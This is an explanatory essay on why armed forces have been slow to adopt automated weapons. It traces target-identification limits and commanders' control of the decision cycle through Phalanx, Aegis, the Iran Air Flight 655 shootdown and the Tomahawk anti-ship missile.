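# Why militaries have been slow to deploy automated weapons: target identification and control of the decision cycle

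## Automated weapons, target identification and the decision cycle

In an automated weapon, a machine performs some of the steps between detecting a target and firing at it. Examples range from the homing torpedoes of the Second World War to the ship defences navies have had since 1980, which can find, track and shoot down a missile without further human action once a crew has switched them to automatic. The human share of an attack has mostly not shrunk since then, even though computers have become vastly faster and sensors much cheaper. A typical drone strike in Ukraine, by either side, takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, knows of no report that the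 United States has deployed an offensive weapon that picks its own targets, though he adds that no official has ruled it out.

### What machines took over, and when

Militaries have been slow to deploy automated weapons, but not uniformly so. Most of the dates below come from *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense.

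- 1943: Allied aircraft began dropping the "Fido" torpedo, which used underwater microphones to steer itself towards the noise of a German submarine.
- Late 1950s: SAGE, the computer network for the air defence of the continental United States, turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one. The operators gave the orders.
- 1979: The US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine for deep water that released a torpedo when its sonar picked up a hostile submarine.
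- 1980s: The Phalanx gun, and after it the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, brought automatic modes for attacks too fast or too large for a crew.
- Early 1980s: The Tomahawk anti-ship missile could fly a search pattern for a ship that had moved since launch. The Navy never used it in combat and no longer has it.
- After 1991: LOCAAS, a small American missile that could search 62 square miles for mobile launchers, passed its tests. Pentagon leaders declined to field it because they feared it would hit the wrong thing.
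- 2003: In Iraq, US forces used the CBU-105, a bomb that scatters 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, each warhead finding its own.
- 2020s: Drones with a fully autonomous mode appeared in several wars.

The last entry is the least certain. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, lists Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where forces used such weapons for attack. But forces can use a weapon without switching on its autonomous mode, and Heller concedes that this may be true of two of the drones he names in Ukraine. A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better evidence. According to a *New York Times* investigation of the wreckage, cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, human operators directed the drone to the station, and its image-recognition software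 then appears to have picked out the target, probably propane tanks.

CSIS nonetheless says that no one has fielded full autonomy on the drone itself, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The inconsistency may come from its demanding standard for full autonomy, under which the operator would give the drone a goal and the drone would plan the route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target and work out how to strike it. A weapon can fall well short of that standard and still choose what it hits.

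### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether the weapon or an operator picks the target. The usual definition comes from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular one, such as a specific flotilla or flight of aircraft, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. A missile that a crew fires at four ships on its radar is semi-autonomous, even if the missile's seeker determines which of the four it hits. The same missile is autonomous if it is sent to attack any ship of a certain class in a stretch of sea.

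Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on how people use it as much as on how it is built. The directive treats the many homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Tan describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, the American definitions do not settle whether a human selected the targets by choosing the group or the drones are selecting them.

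Military staffs choose targets by narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, as Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Even a fully autonomous weapon does only the last part of this selection, matching what its sensors detect against a profile that people normally write.

Read literally, the standard definition covers much old equipment. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar transmissions, as examples. They regard this breadth as a defect. But it also helps correct the idea that armed forces have refused autonomous weapons altogether, although the US directive does not cover mines.

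Governments did not agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapons until 4 September 2026, in a group of experts meeting under a UN arms convention. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the concern that, under this wording, a distant sensor or a piece of analysis software might count as part of a weapon merely because it can supply data to one.

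A common shorthand places the human in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can stop an attack that the machine has begun, and a person out of the loop does neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons under human supervision, and fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that he would rather drop these terms, because they suggest a continuous oversight that many ordinary guided weapons do not allow. His objection is reasonable, since a pilot who approves a shot and cannot call the missile back still counts as "in the loop", regardless of how long before impact the pilot approved it or what the pilot knew at the time.

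### One aircraft, six steps

Soldiers call the sequence of an attack the kill chain and often list its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In an invented example, a frigate is patrolling a narrow sea in wartime, with airliners overhead and allied aircraft returning from raids. Its radar detects an object 150 kilometres away, heading for the ship at 800 kilometres an hour. The captain wants the matter settled before the object comes within 30 kilometres, which leaves nine minutes.

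The radar *finds* the object when an echo stands out from the clutter of waves, rain and birds. The system *fixes* the object by taking its direction from the antenna and its distance from the echo's delay. It *tracks* the object by joining successive echoes into a single path with a course and a speed. Machines took over this work early. SAGE was producing tracks by the end of the 1950s, and the US Navy began developing a smaller version for its ships in 1956.

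Next the crew must *target* the object, which means establishing what it is, whether they may attack it and with which weapon. Computers help by ranking the tracks and proposing a weapon, but an officer normally makes the judgement. If the captain gives the order to *engage*, the missile mostly guides itself to the target, as Fido did in 1943. The crew then *assesses* the result, perhaps by watching whether the track disappears. Sari notes that Phalanx has automated this check since 1980. Across most weapons, however, automation began at the two ends of the chain and has advanced slowly in the middle.

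Identifying the target and deciding whether to fire are simpler when the target is an incoming anti-ship missile. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, gives the crew a little over 80 seconds before impact. Almost nothing friendly or civilian behaves like that, so the crew has little to deliberate about and little time to do it. This largely explains why navies first accepted automatic fire against such missiles.

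### Detecting an aircraft and knowing what it is

With the aircraft nine minutes away, the crew faces several questions that are often lumped together as "target identification". The crew must first detect that something is there, then classify it, say as a twin-engined jet, from its speed, height, radar echo and transmissions. They may still not know whose aircraft it is, since opposing air forces sometimes fly the same type, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Su-25. Even if they are sure it is an enemy aircraft, they still need permission to attack.

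The standard aid to identifying an aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe). A ship transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder (a combined receiver and transmitter) on the aircraft detects it and sends a coded reply. The ship's equipment matches that reply to a radar track by its direction and timing. Military versions use encryption, with keys that units change on a schedule, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

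The lack of a reply proves much less than a correct reply does. An enemy will not answer correctly, but neither will a friendly aircraft whose transponder has broken down or whose crew loaded the wrong key. A friendly crew may also have switched the transponder off to avoid giving away its position, or the aircraft's body may block the antenna in a turn. An airliner carries a civil transponder, which answers civil questions but has no key for the military one.

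Suppose that 1,000 friendly and 20 hostile aircraft pass the frigate in a month, and that 2 per cent of the friendly ones fail to answer. The crew will meet 20 silent friends and 20 silent enemies, so a silent aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. If the failure rate fell to half a per cent, five of the 25 silent aircraft would still be friendly. Other evidence, such as a flight plan, a reply by voice radio or a look from a fighter pilot, improves these odds, but collecting it uses up the nine minutes. A faster computer does not improve them, because it still lacks the aircraft's answer.

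The rules of engagement determine what the crew may do about a silent aircraft. These orders set out when, against what and on whose authority a force may fire. Western air-defence units commonly work under one of three settings. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, "weapons tight" allows it against aircraft that the crew has positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows it against any aircraft that the crew has not identified as friendly. The crew may therefore fire on the same silent aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Commanders change the setting as the danger rises and falls. If a machine makes the decision to fire, they have to decide in advance whether it needs proof that an aircraft is hostile or only a lack of proof that it is friendly.

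Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into four parts. The frigate's crew must gather information, judge its reliability, decide whether an object of that description is a lawful target, and establish that the conclusion applies to this particular aircraft. The last part is the problem for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying an object that the weapon has not yet found, so the duty must continue after activation, with the machine doing some of the checking.

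People are not especially good at identifying targets either. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. He expects better software to reduce such errors, but accepts that autonomous weapons are more likely than semi-autonomous ones to hit friendly forces or civilians, because no person has selected the target beforehand. The United States has therefore restricted autonomous weapons to certain classes of target and limited the area and duration of their search.

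CAPTOR avoided the problem almost entirely because its sonar ignored surface ships, no civilian traffic travelled at the depths it covered, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept away. Horowitz argues more generally that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well. He thinks ships and aircraft are more promising targets, and that an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could encounter almost anything.

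### The commander's cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described decision-making in conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now widely known as the OODA loop. On the frigate, observing means taking in the track, the missing IFF answer and the radio traffic. Orienting means interpreting them in the light of training, experience and expectation; a captain who has just read a warning of an air raid may interpret them quite differently from one who has the airline timetable in mind. Deciding means choosing whether to fire, send a warning, change course or wait another minute. Acting carries out that choice and changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. Boyd argued that the side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to circumstances that have already passed. An automated weapon offers that speed,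 but some of the orienting and deciding passes from the commander on the spot to the people who set up the machine, perhaps months earlier.

One explanation for the slow and uneven spread of automated weapons is that armed forces cannot reliably know what such a weapon will fire at, except where nearly everything it could encounter is hostile. The other is that commanders are reluctant to hand over parts of their decision cycle, even to a machine that identifies targets well.

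If target identification is the obstacle, automation would probably advance wherever sensors improve or the surroundings are empty, whereas if the obstacle is control of the decision cycle, officers would probably hold back even there. Procurement rules, manufacturers' interests and the habits of the services, among other things, could also produce either pattern.

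## Ship defences that can fire on their own: Phalanx, Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Warships got weapons that can fire automatically before most other parts of the armed forces did, and they have carried them for more than 40 years. The best-known example is Phalanx, a 20-millimetre rotary-barrel gun mounted with its own radars and computer. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx is the only gun of its kind in service that can carry out the whole kill chain alone. It works without the ship's other systems, though a crew can connect it to them.

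### How Phalanx chooses what to shoot

A search radar sweeps the air around the ship. When it picks up a repeated echo, the computer works out the object's distance, speed and course. It then checks that the object is getting closer, that its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, and that its course could still bring it into the ship. If the object passes all three checks, a second radar with a narrower beam takes over the tracking, and the gun swings to a point ahead of the object. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire once the object is within range. It fires 75 rounds a second, which empties a full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 20 seconds. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim while the gun is still firing. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search begins again.

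None of these tests establishes who the object belongs to. Phalanx does not use IFF, and a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass all of them.

### Fifty seconds

The argument for accepting such a crude test is that the ship has little time. Suppose clutter from the sea hides the sea-skimming missile in the earlier example until it is 15 kilometres from the frigate, instead of 25. At 300 metres a second, it will arrive in 15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* puts the reach of Phalanx at about a mile, or 1.6 kilometres. The missile crosses that distance in a little over five seconds, long enough for the gun to fire some 400 rounds. This leaves about 45 seconds for everything that must happen before the gun fires.

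If a person had to approve the shot, an operator might spend ten of those 45 seconds making sure that the echo is real. Reporting it and having the captain take the report in might use another ten, one question and its answer fifteen, and the order five, which leaves five seconds. An alert crew could do this once, but it would struggle if a second missile came from another direction. A missile flying twice as fast would allow only 25 seconds in all. The speed in the example is realistic, since a Silkworm missile that Iraqi forces fired at the battleship Missouri in February 1991 flew at 605 knots, or 311 metres a second, according to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*.

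The same sums show that a person can do little to supervise the gun once it is in automatic mode. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* lists Phalanx as a weapon with a human on the loop, and the crew can order it to hold fire, but they are unlikely to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the gun within five seconds. In practice, the crew controls the gun mostly by deciding when to switch on automatic mode.

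Leaving a ship's automatic defences off can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, about 30 seconds apart, while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy* recounts that the attack killed 37 sailors and that the ship never fired a weapon in its own defence.

### Writing the rules for Aegis in advance

Aegis covers far more sky than Phalanx. It links a long-range radar, which can track many objects at once, to computers, displays and missiles with a range of tens of miles. Crews control it partly through "doctrine statements", rules that determine what the computers do with any track that meets certain conditions.

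The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists several automatic rules that were active on the cruiser Vincennes on the day it shot down an airliner. One would label any unidentified aircraft or missile as an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. Another sent an IFF challenge once a minute to tracks more than five nautical miles away. Others alerted an operator when an inbound aircraft came within certain distances.

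These rules only label, challenge or warn. A firing rule has the same form but ends in a launch. A crew might tell the computers to engage anything below 300 feet that is closing at more than 500 knots and has come within 15 miles. The crew then chooses how much of the engagement to automate. In manual mode, operators take each step themselves. In the semi-automatic modes, the computers prepare an attack on any track that fits a rule, then wait for a person to order the launch. In the mode called Auto-Special, they launch without an order unless someone intervenes.

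A training slide for naval officers, the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, leaves automatic tracking and firing to the ship's "command discretion". Even in this posture, it requires an operator to take a further action before any weapon can fire.

Captains could therefore automate one weapon and keep control of another. In early 1988 an American captain in the Gulf watched a Silkworm missile approach and came within a minute or so of firing an anti-aircraft missile at it. He held back, but he had set his Phalanx to fire automatically if the Silkworm came close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. The automatic setting was for the last few seconds, when he would have had no time to decide.

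### Why navies accepted automatic fire

Shortage of time alone would not have justified letting these weapons fire on their own. A test of speed and course usually identifies an anti-ship missile correctly, because little else flies like one. The defended area is also small. A circle one mile in radius covers about three square miles, a twentieth of what the LOCAAS missile could search, and friendly pilots can learn to stay out of it. Finally, the crew can hold fire or return to manual control when friendly forces come near. Work considers this especially important for Aegis and Patriot, whose missiles reach into airspace that friendly aircraft use.

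Some of these conditions fail for the targets added in a later version of Phalanx. In 1999 the Navy fitted the first Block 1B, which has an infrared camera and can also fire at small boats, helicopters and light aircraft. According to an older U.S. Navy fact sheet, the gun engages missiles automatically but has a "man-in-the-loop" for these newer targets. A fishing boat can look much like an attacking speedboat on radar, but the camera lets an operator look at the target before firing.

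The Navy may have kept a person in the loop against boats because identification was harder, because there was time for a person to decide, or for both reasons. The gun and the service stayed the same while the human role changed, which seems to favour target identification as the explanation. But the time available also changed, since a boat doing 40 knots takes more than a minute to cross the last mile.

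### Three accidents with Phalanx

On 10 October 1989, the American amphibious ship El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the US east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds struck the bridge of another ship, Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The wreckage still met the gun's criteria for a target, which did not include whether anyone was behind it.

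In the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett hit the battleship Missouri in a similar way. Missouri had launched chaff, clouds of reflective strips that confuse a missile's radar. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, without injuring anyone, according to Military Wiki, which places the accident during a real Silkworm attack before dawn on 25 February. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, when another ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. The second account is probably better, because it separates the morning attack from the afternoon alarm and explains how people came to confuse them. If it is right, there was no incoming missile when the Phalanx fired.

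Human error was the main cause of the third accident. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported a Japanese official's suggestion that a mechanical fault was to blame. The newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese investigation instead blamed the gunnery officer, who ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who failed to catch the error. Both aviators ejected safely.

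The aircraft was flying at 340 knots with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*. The target would therefore have reached any given point only about half a minute after the aircraft. With the gun released that early, the aircraft was the first object to meet its criteria.

One person died in the three accidents. The record suggests that a small defended area better protects friendly forces from being targeted by the gun than from being hit by bullets that fly past the target. Navies kept using the gun, so they evidently considered that risk tolerable compared with the danger of another missile attack like the one on the USS Stark.

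### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The worst accident involving an Aegis ship happened on 3 July 1988, and people decided to fire. The Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran was attacking merchant shipping during its war with Iraq. After the attack on the Stark, American commanders had told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at first. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft.

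The following account comes from the U.S. Department of Defense investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Investigators had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks, the transponder replies and many of the operators' button presses.

At 10:13 local time the Vincennes and another American ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Aegis picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. Under a standing order, the crew labelled every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

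At about 10:20 the operator responsible for identification saw a transponder reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. The airliner had sent no such reply. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen just after take-off, but he was reading transponders on a separate device that did not follow the selected track. He had to move its listening zone by hand, and he left it where he had first placed it, over the airport, for almost 90 seconds. Layers of air over the warm sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

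At 10:21 the Vincennes told its headquarters that it would fire on what its crew took to be an F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but ordered a warning first. The ship was already broadcasting warnings on military and civil distress frequencies. The airliner never answered, and investigators thought its pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the civil frequency. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

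Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because his ship had detected no fighter radar. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the Vincennes turned at 30 knots to aim the other at the boats. The turn was so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began calling out on the internal circuit that it was descending. He repeated this whenever there was a gap and was eventually shouting. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, eight nautical miles from the ship, and killed all 290 people on board.

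The tapes and the crew's reports differed on almost every point that might have distinguished an airliner from an attacker:

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; several recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Transponder | Only Mode III, code 6760, which the control tower had assigned | Mode II, code 1100, linked to F-14s |
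| Speed near launch | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, some 3 miles from its centre | Leaving the airway for an attack position |

About seven minutes passed between detection and impact. Rogers had roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The first report of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. He had over four times as long as the crew in the missile example, but his question was much harder to answer.

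The crew, not an automatic rule, fired the missiles. In the last two minutes one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar beam to guide them, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons. Of the ship's two Phalanx guns, one was broken and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

### Correct data and an uncertain identity

Newspapers and the Pentagon soon blamed human error, and there is good evidence for this. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* wrote that "Blame fell not on the machines but on the men". Pentagon investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Navy medical specialists suggested that, once the petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14, he unconsciously distorted what he read to fit that belief. The officer advising Rogers on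 air defence had the correct altitude on a console in front of him and did not check it. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that this officer's last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal.

The displays made the error easier to make. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a small panel of figures and say it aloud. Investigators thought that the petty officer might have confused range with altitude, or that he gave only the falling range and others took it for altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the secretary of defense responded by promising changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and disciplined nobody. Work argues that better automation for combining and processing data might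 have prevented the shootdown, because the commanders were overloaded.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew a different lesson in his endorsement of the investigation. He wrote that nobody had promised Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. In his view, even with perfect reporting, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was flying straight at him and would not answer. An attacker could use a civil transponder code or none, and could hide in an airway. American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft do both. Speed was also of little use in telling the aircraft apart, since an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400.

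Crowe had some interest in playing down the errors. His own first account had the aircraft diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. His argument also proves less than he wanted, because a steady climb makes an attack less likely even though it does not rule one out. Investigators called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. The frigate Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain saw it at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but it shows that the available data could support a better guess than the one made on the Vincennes.

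Crowe was right, though, that correct data could not have produced certainty, and this matters more for automation. If the crew had left the decision to Aegis, the computers would have used the right altitude and been unaffected by stress. They would not have fired on Flight 655 if the rule was to shoot only at low or diving aircraft. But if the rule was to fire on any "assumed enemy" that came within ten miles and ignored warnings, they would have shot it down, because the standing order had already given it that label. The result would have depended on what officers had assumed when they wrote the rule. The investigators noted the underlying problem in 1988, which was that naval weapons could reach targets too distant for sensors to evaluate, and could often react before the sensors had evaluated a target.

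The mismatch has persisted through several generations of equipment. The cruiser Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). On 22 December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, it shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea that was returning to the aircraft carrier the cruiser was there to protect. Both crew members ejected. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18F.

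## Missiles that look for their own target: the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, Brimstone and Harpy

Phalanx and Aegis fire at objects that come towards a ship. A missile that flies out to find an enemy can't use approach as a clue, because most of the ships or vehicles it passes are not attacking anyone. It has to rely on a distinctive signature, a feature that its sensors can measure and that few other things in the area share. The noise of a submerged submarine is one such signature, and it is a large part of why CAPTOR was safe. A surface ship is harder to identify, since a merchant tanker can return as strong a radar echo as a cruiser.

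### Firing at a ship beyond the horizon

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the US Navy in the early 1970s, pushed for a missile that could hit Soviet warships from hundreds of miles away. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, or TASM, went to sea on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute. It carried a 1,000-pound warhead about 250 nautical miles, while the Navy's existing anti-ship missile, Harpoon, reached about 60. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a 1981 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, put the cost at about $4.4 million a missile, five times that of Harpoon.

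A crew firing a Tomahawk at a ship 250 miles away could not see its target, because a ship's radar reaches other ships only as far as the horizon, some 20 miles away. Someone else had to find the target. Holland's *Outlaw Shark* describes the exercise of that name as the first successful attempt to combine several systems so that a crew could attack a ship beyond the range of its own sensors. The network that followed drew on satellites, patrol aircraft and stations that took bearings on radio transmissions. Between reports, it updated each ship's plotted position using the ship's estimated course and speed. Better computers and communications cut the delay in getting sensor data to the shooter from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour, according to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the history blog Naval Gazing that relies mainly on a book by the naval analyst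 Norman Friedman.

The crew launched the missile on a bearing, with an estimate of the range. A booster rocket lifted it clear of the ship, then its wings unfolded and a small jet engine took over. Land-attack Tomahawks found their way by comparing the ground below with a stored map. That didn't work over water, so TASM steered by measuring its own movements. It began to weave in a search pattern some distance before it reached the target's expected position. A passive receiver listened for radar transmissions from enemy ships, while the missile's own radar searched for echoes. Once the radar had locked on to a ship, the missile dropped to just above the waves and flew at it. It could climb briefly for a better fix, or turn to strike from an unexpected side, as the directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes.

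Nobody could correct the missile after launch. The Soviet navy sent aircraft to watch the target and pass updates to its missiles in flight, but American submariners put stealth first and would not accept such communication. The search also used a lot of fuel. Naval Gazing gives the missile's range as 450 nautical miles if it flew straight and 250 with a search at the end.

### Three or four wrong ships

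The missile had to pick out its target on its own, possibly from among several neutral ships. A flight of 250 nautical miles at 500 knots lasts half an hour, and in that time a warship steaming at 30 knots can move 15 nautical miles. The crew does not know which way the warship went, so it may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 15 nautical miles and an area of about 707 square nautical miles (π × 15²). With one neutral ship for every 200 square nautical miles, the circle holds about 3.5 of them on average.

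If the missile attacks the first ship it finds and is equally likely to find any of them first, it has a one in four chance of hitting the right target when three neutral ships are present, and a one in five chance when there are four neutral ships.

This assumes that the reported position was fresh at launch, which it rarely was. The distance a ship can have moved grows in step with the age of the report, but the area grows with the square of it. Three times the delay gives nine times the area, and so nine times as many neutral ships:

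| Age of the position when the missile arrives | Distance a 30-knot ship can have moved | Area (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes (Harpoon at 60 miles, fresh report) | 3.6 miles | 41 | 0.2 |
| 30 minutes (TASM at 250 miles, fresh report) | 15 miles | 707 | 3.5 |
| 90 minutes (TASM, report an hour old at launch) | 45 miles | 6,362 | 32 |
| 3.5 hours (TASM, report three hours old at launch) | 105 miles | 34,636 | 173 |

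The table is pessimistic in one respect, because warships seldom run at full speed in a random direction, and a staff that has followed one for a day can usually guess where it is heading. An article in The Submarine Review, written when the missile was new, argued for relying on such guesses. In its example, a coast watcher sees an enemy cruiser leave port at speed, heading north-west. A day later, underwater microphones give a bearing on a fast warship that could be the cruiser, and two days after that an American submarine hears a large, fast warship. The submarine's captain does not know the range, but can aim ahead of the cruiser and leave the missile's radar on all the way. The article gave the missile a good chance of a hit whether the cruiser was 60, 120 or 180 miles away.

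It probably would have had one if the sea had been otherwise empty. But a radar that sweeps a strip 15 miles wide and 180 miles long covers 2,700 square miles, which would contain 13 or 14 neutral ships at the density used above.

CIMSEC (2024), a website on naval affairs, argues that a warship's manoeuvres after launch do little to protect it, because a ship that has moved 15 miles is probably still within the area a single seeker can search. The site makes an exception for flights as long as Tomahawk's. The argument is a good reason to expect the missile to find the ship, but a seeker that can search everywhere the target might have gone will also detect the neutral ships there, and the missile must still be able to tell them from the target.

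TASM's passive receiver was meant to identify ships by their radar. A Soviet cruiser's radar pulses differ in frequency and rhythm from those of a merchant ship's navigation radar, which makes them a much better signature than an echo. But a ship's captain can switch the radar off. The blog Naval Gazing points out that ships tend to switch their radars on when they notice a missile coming, which helps, but only once the missile is close enough to be noticed. The blog also mentions reports that the receiver could recognise only one type of radar, fitted to a class of just two Soviet helicopter carriers. If so, the missile had little more than a radar echo by which to identify the rest of the Soviet fleet.

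The blog also describes a simulation from the 1980s in which 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ones. The other 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended target, but only 12 per cent did. These figures are second-hand, and the results depend heavily on how many neutral ships the simulation included. Half the missiles hit some enemy ship, which many officers might have accepted in an all-out war with the Soviet Union. But about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, which would be very hard to accept in anything short of such a war.

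### Why the Navy gave it up

The Navy knew about the problem before it deployed the missile. GAO's 1981 report described the Navy's own evaluation of tests and fleet exercises from 1978, which found that the Navy's ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon was seriously limited. Identifying ships was among the weakest parts of this process. Some Navy officials expected to show an acceptable system for submarines by that December. The auditors were sceptical because the tests had no specific criteria for success and took place in a structured environment.

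The auditors also questioned whether the Navy needed TASM, because nobody had officially approved the mission need and they considered the threat it was meant to counter relatively low. The Navy deployed it anyway. Poor target identification was therefore not enough to keep the missile off ships while the Navy still faced a Soviet fleet.

The U.S. Navy removed the Tomahawk anti-ship missile from its warships in 1994, according to CSIS. The nearest thing to an official explanation is in GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995). Navy officials told the auditors that they had reduced the missile's mission because it was not particularly suited to coastal waters, which might be crowded with warships and other vessels. The Navy had intended it for use in the open ocean against ships in a battle group. The U.S. Naval Institute's history also attributes the withdrawal to the difficulty of identifying and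 targeting ships several hundred miles away, and adds that the missile was so slow that a fast ship could move a long way during its flight. Naval Gazing instead stresses that the Navy was quick to discard the missile once the Cold War ended.

None of these accounts estimates how much each cause contributed, and the two are hard to separate because they arose at the same time. When the Soviet navy stopped being the likely opponent, the Navy lost the targets for which it had bought the missile, so hitting the right ship was worth less. It also began to plan for fighting near coasts, where the 707 square miles would contain more neutral ships and identifying the target would be much harder.

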